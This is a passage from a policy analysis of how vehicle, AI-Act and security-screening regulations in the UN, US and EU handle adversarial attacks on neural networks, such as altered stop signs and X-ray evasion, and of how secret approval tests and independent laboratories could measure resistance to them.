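Secondary sources disagree on some of the dates. The table in Pavlitska and colleagues' study gives 2022 for ISO/PAS 8800, while the study's reference list correctly gives 2024. The table also gives 2022 for UL 4600, which is the year of the second edition; the first appeared in 2020 and the third in 2023.

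Neither safety nor security work fully covers adversarial stickers. ISO 21448 covers cameras and networks that perform poorly even though nothing is broken. That describes the weakness well, but the standard leaves deliberate attacks to security engineers, who mostly protect computers and communication links. A sticker on somebody else's lorry tampers with neither, so the safety and security teams could each assume that the other is responsible. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint process in which both teams start from the same description of the system and compare their results.

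According to one assessment, ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on the weaknesses of neural networks. But none of the five standards sets a maximum success rate for attacks, so two companies can follow the same standard and sell cars with very different resistance to attacks.

### The UN rules

UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the EU, Japan and elsewhere. A carmaker must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and protect and test the vehicle accordingly. In the EU, the requirement has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes an annex of threats that manufacturers must consider. The entry closest to an adversarial attack is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex appears not to mention images designed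 to fool a neural network. A regulator could reasonably treat an altered sign as the same kind of threat, but either the manufacturer has to raise it in its risk assessment or the regulator has to ask about it.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

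Neither text binds carmakers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), a law firm's summary from before the vote, explains what the two texts require. They apply from Level 3 upwards, so they don't cover supervised systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case, a document that sets out safety claims and the arguments and evidence for them. The car must also have cybersecurity protection, and the manufacturer must monitor its cars in use and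 report significant safety events.

This approach leaves much of the choice of tests to the manufacturer. According to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Regulators check whether the company has considered reasonably foreseeable conditions. After almost a decade of published attacks on stop signs, a company could hardly call an altered sign unforeseeable. But it could argue that the risk is low, citing the attacks' poor success rate in tests on production cars. The regulator would need its own expertise to judge whether those tests resembled what a skilled attacker would do.

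Reporting rules could also miss an attack. The accompanying guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes reportable cybersecurity incidents partly as threats to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's computers. A poster on the road does not damage those computers. The company would probably still report a resulting crash, but possibly as an ordinary perception error.

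GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Governments could use these rounds to add a requirement on adversarial attacks.

### The United States

The United States voted for the UN texts but has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. NHTSA began work on performance requirements on 10 March 2026 and expects the process to produce one or more federal standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

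US law may make it difficult to include a realistic adversarial test in a federal vehicle standard. The standard must state its requirements in objective terms, and a manufacturer must be able to check that its car meets them. A fixed set of altered signs would meet both conditions, but companies could train their networks on those signs, and such training protects much less well against patterns that vary, as the road posters showed. An adaptive attack is a better test, but its result depends on the skill of the people who design it. The standard could instead specify the attack method, the computing time and the information available to the testers, and let the testers generate new patterns for each car.

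Until such a standard exists, NHTSA mainly learns of problems after they happen. Companies must report certain crashes involving automation. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 driver assistance. Its follow-up on such reports had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. This system can reveal an attack that causes repeated crashes, but only if someone finds the altered object.

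### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The attacks it covers include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks "where appropriate" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The article sets no minimum success rate for these measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

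The EU has postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, although Pavlitska and colleagues give automated driving as an example of a high-risk application under the Act. The EU's vehicle-approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts products under those laws from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. Any duty to resist adversarial attacks would therefore reach carmakers through type approval, and the August 2028 date does not guarantee one. EU rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to document that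 the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

The EU's aviation security law is also in Section B, so the same arrangement applies to AI in the screening equipment that the law covers.

The relevant list for customs scanners is Annex III. Its entries on law enforcement and border control concern people, such as systems that assess the risk a traveller poses or that detect and identify people at a border. Software that searches a container for drugs or weapons does neither, so it is probably not high-risk and Article 15 would not apply. DIRVA, the Lithuanian system that scores railway wagons and lorries, also appears not to be high-risk.

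The answer could depend on what the software is for. Border guards use some scanner networks to detect people hidden in lorries, and a risk score that uses the driver's history may assess a person as well as a load. The Act could therefore require protection against adversarial attacks for software that finds a stowaway but not for software that finds a bomb in the same lorry, which is odd from a safety point of view. The difference arises because the Act's rules here mainly protect people's rights, and failing to detect a bomb does not violate the sender's rights.

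### Who approves screening software?

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) approves equipment that screens air cargo for explosives. Government specialists test products at the Transportation Security Laboratory in New Jersey, sometimes with real explosives. TSA publishes a list of approved devices, but it keeps secret which substances they must detect, in what quantities and how reliably.

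The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, coordinates a similar process. National test centres examine equipment using common methods, and governments use the results when deciding what to approve. ECAC publishes the names of products that meet its standards but not the full tests.

Customs agencies have no comparable international approval for detection software. Each agency writes its own requirements into its contracts, as CBP does. Two technical standards, IEC 62523 and ANSI N42.46, cover cargo scanners. Their tests measure image quality, such as the thickness of steel through which a test object remains visible, so a scanner can pass even if its neural network misses most guns.

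None of the approval tests these bodies have published appears to include an adversarial attack. Their secret tests may include one, but a test with ordinary hidden threats would not reveal the weakness that X-Adv exploited.

### Secret tests and outside scrutiny

Testers have good reasons to keep their images and test objects secret. A smuggler who knew the smallest quantity of explosive in the test could send less than that to lower his risk of being caught. A vendor who had the test images could train on them and get an excellent score without improving the product. Jaccard and colleagues were similarly cautious in their research and avoided naming the threats they had studied.

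Even a secret test becomes less reliable if vendors can take it repeatedly. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a detector to a test with 400 threat images, and each version truly finds 90 per cent of threats. Chance moves each score by about 1.5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 93 per cent on average. If the pass mark is 92, the vendor will probably pass with a product that should fail. Testers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or replacing the images.

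Secrecy gives less protection against an attacker who can get the product. In 2014, researchers from three US universities reported that they had bought a used Rapiscan body scanner on eBay and found ways to carry a knife, a gun and simulated explosives past it. The TSA had used the same model in airports until 2013. That scanner did not rely on a neural network, but a car that does is much easier to buy.

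Trade secrets also limit what outsiders can find out. The X-Adv researchers used one manufacturer's scanner, but its customers still don't know whether the attack would have worked on the manufacturer's own detection software. The maker of the production car that missed altered stop signs learned about the weakness privately, but the researchers did not name the model, so owners cannot tell that their cars are affected.

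An independent laboratory could test a product under a confidentiality agreement, with full access to the product's neural network. After giving the vendor time to fix any weakness, it could publish the miss rates with and without an attack, measured at the threshold the operator uses, so that buyers could compare products. It could keep the threat objects and the successful attack patterns secret. This would cost more than running a fixed set of images, because skilled people would have to design a new attack for every product and repeat the work after major software updates.
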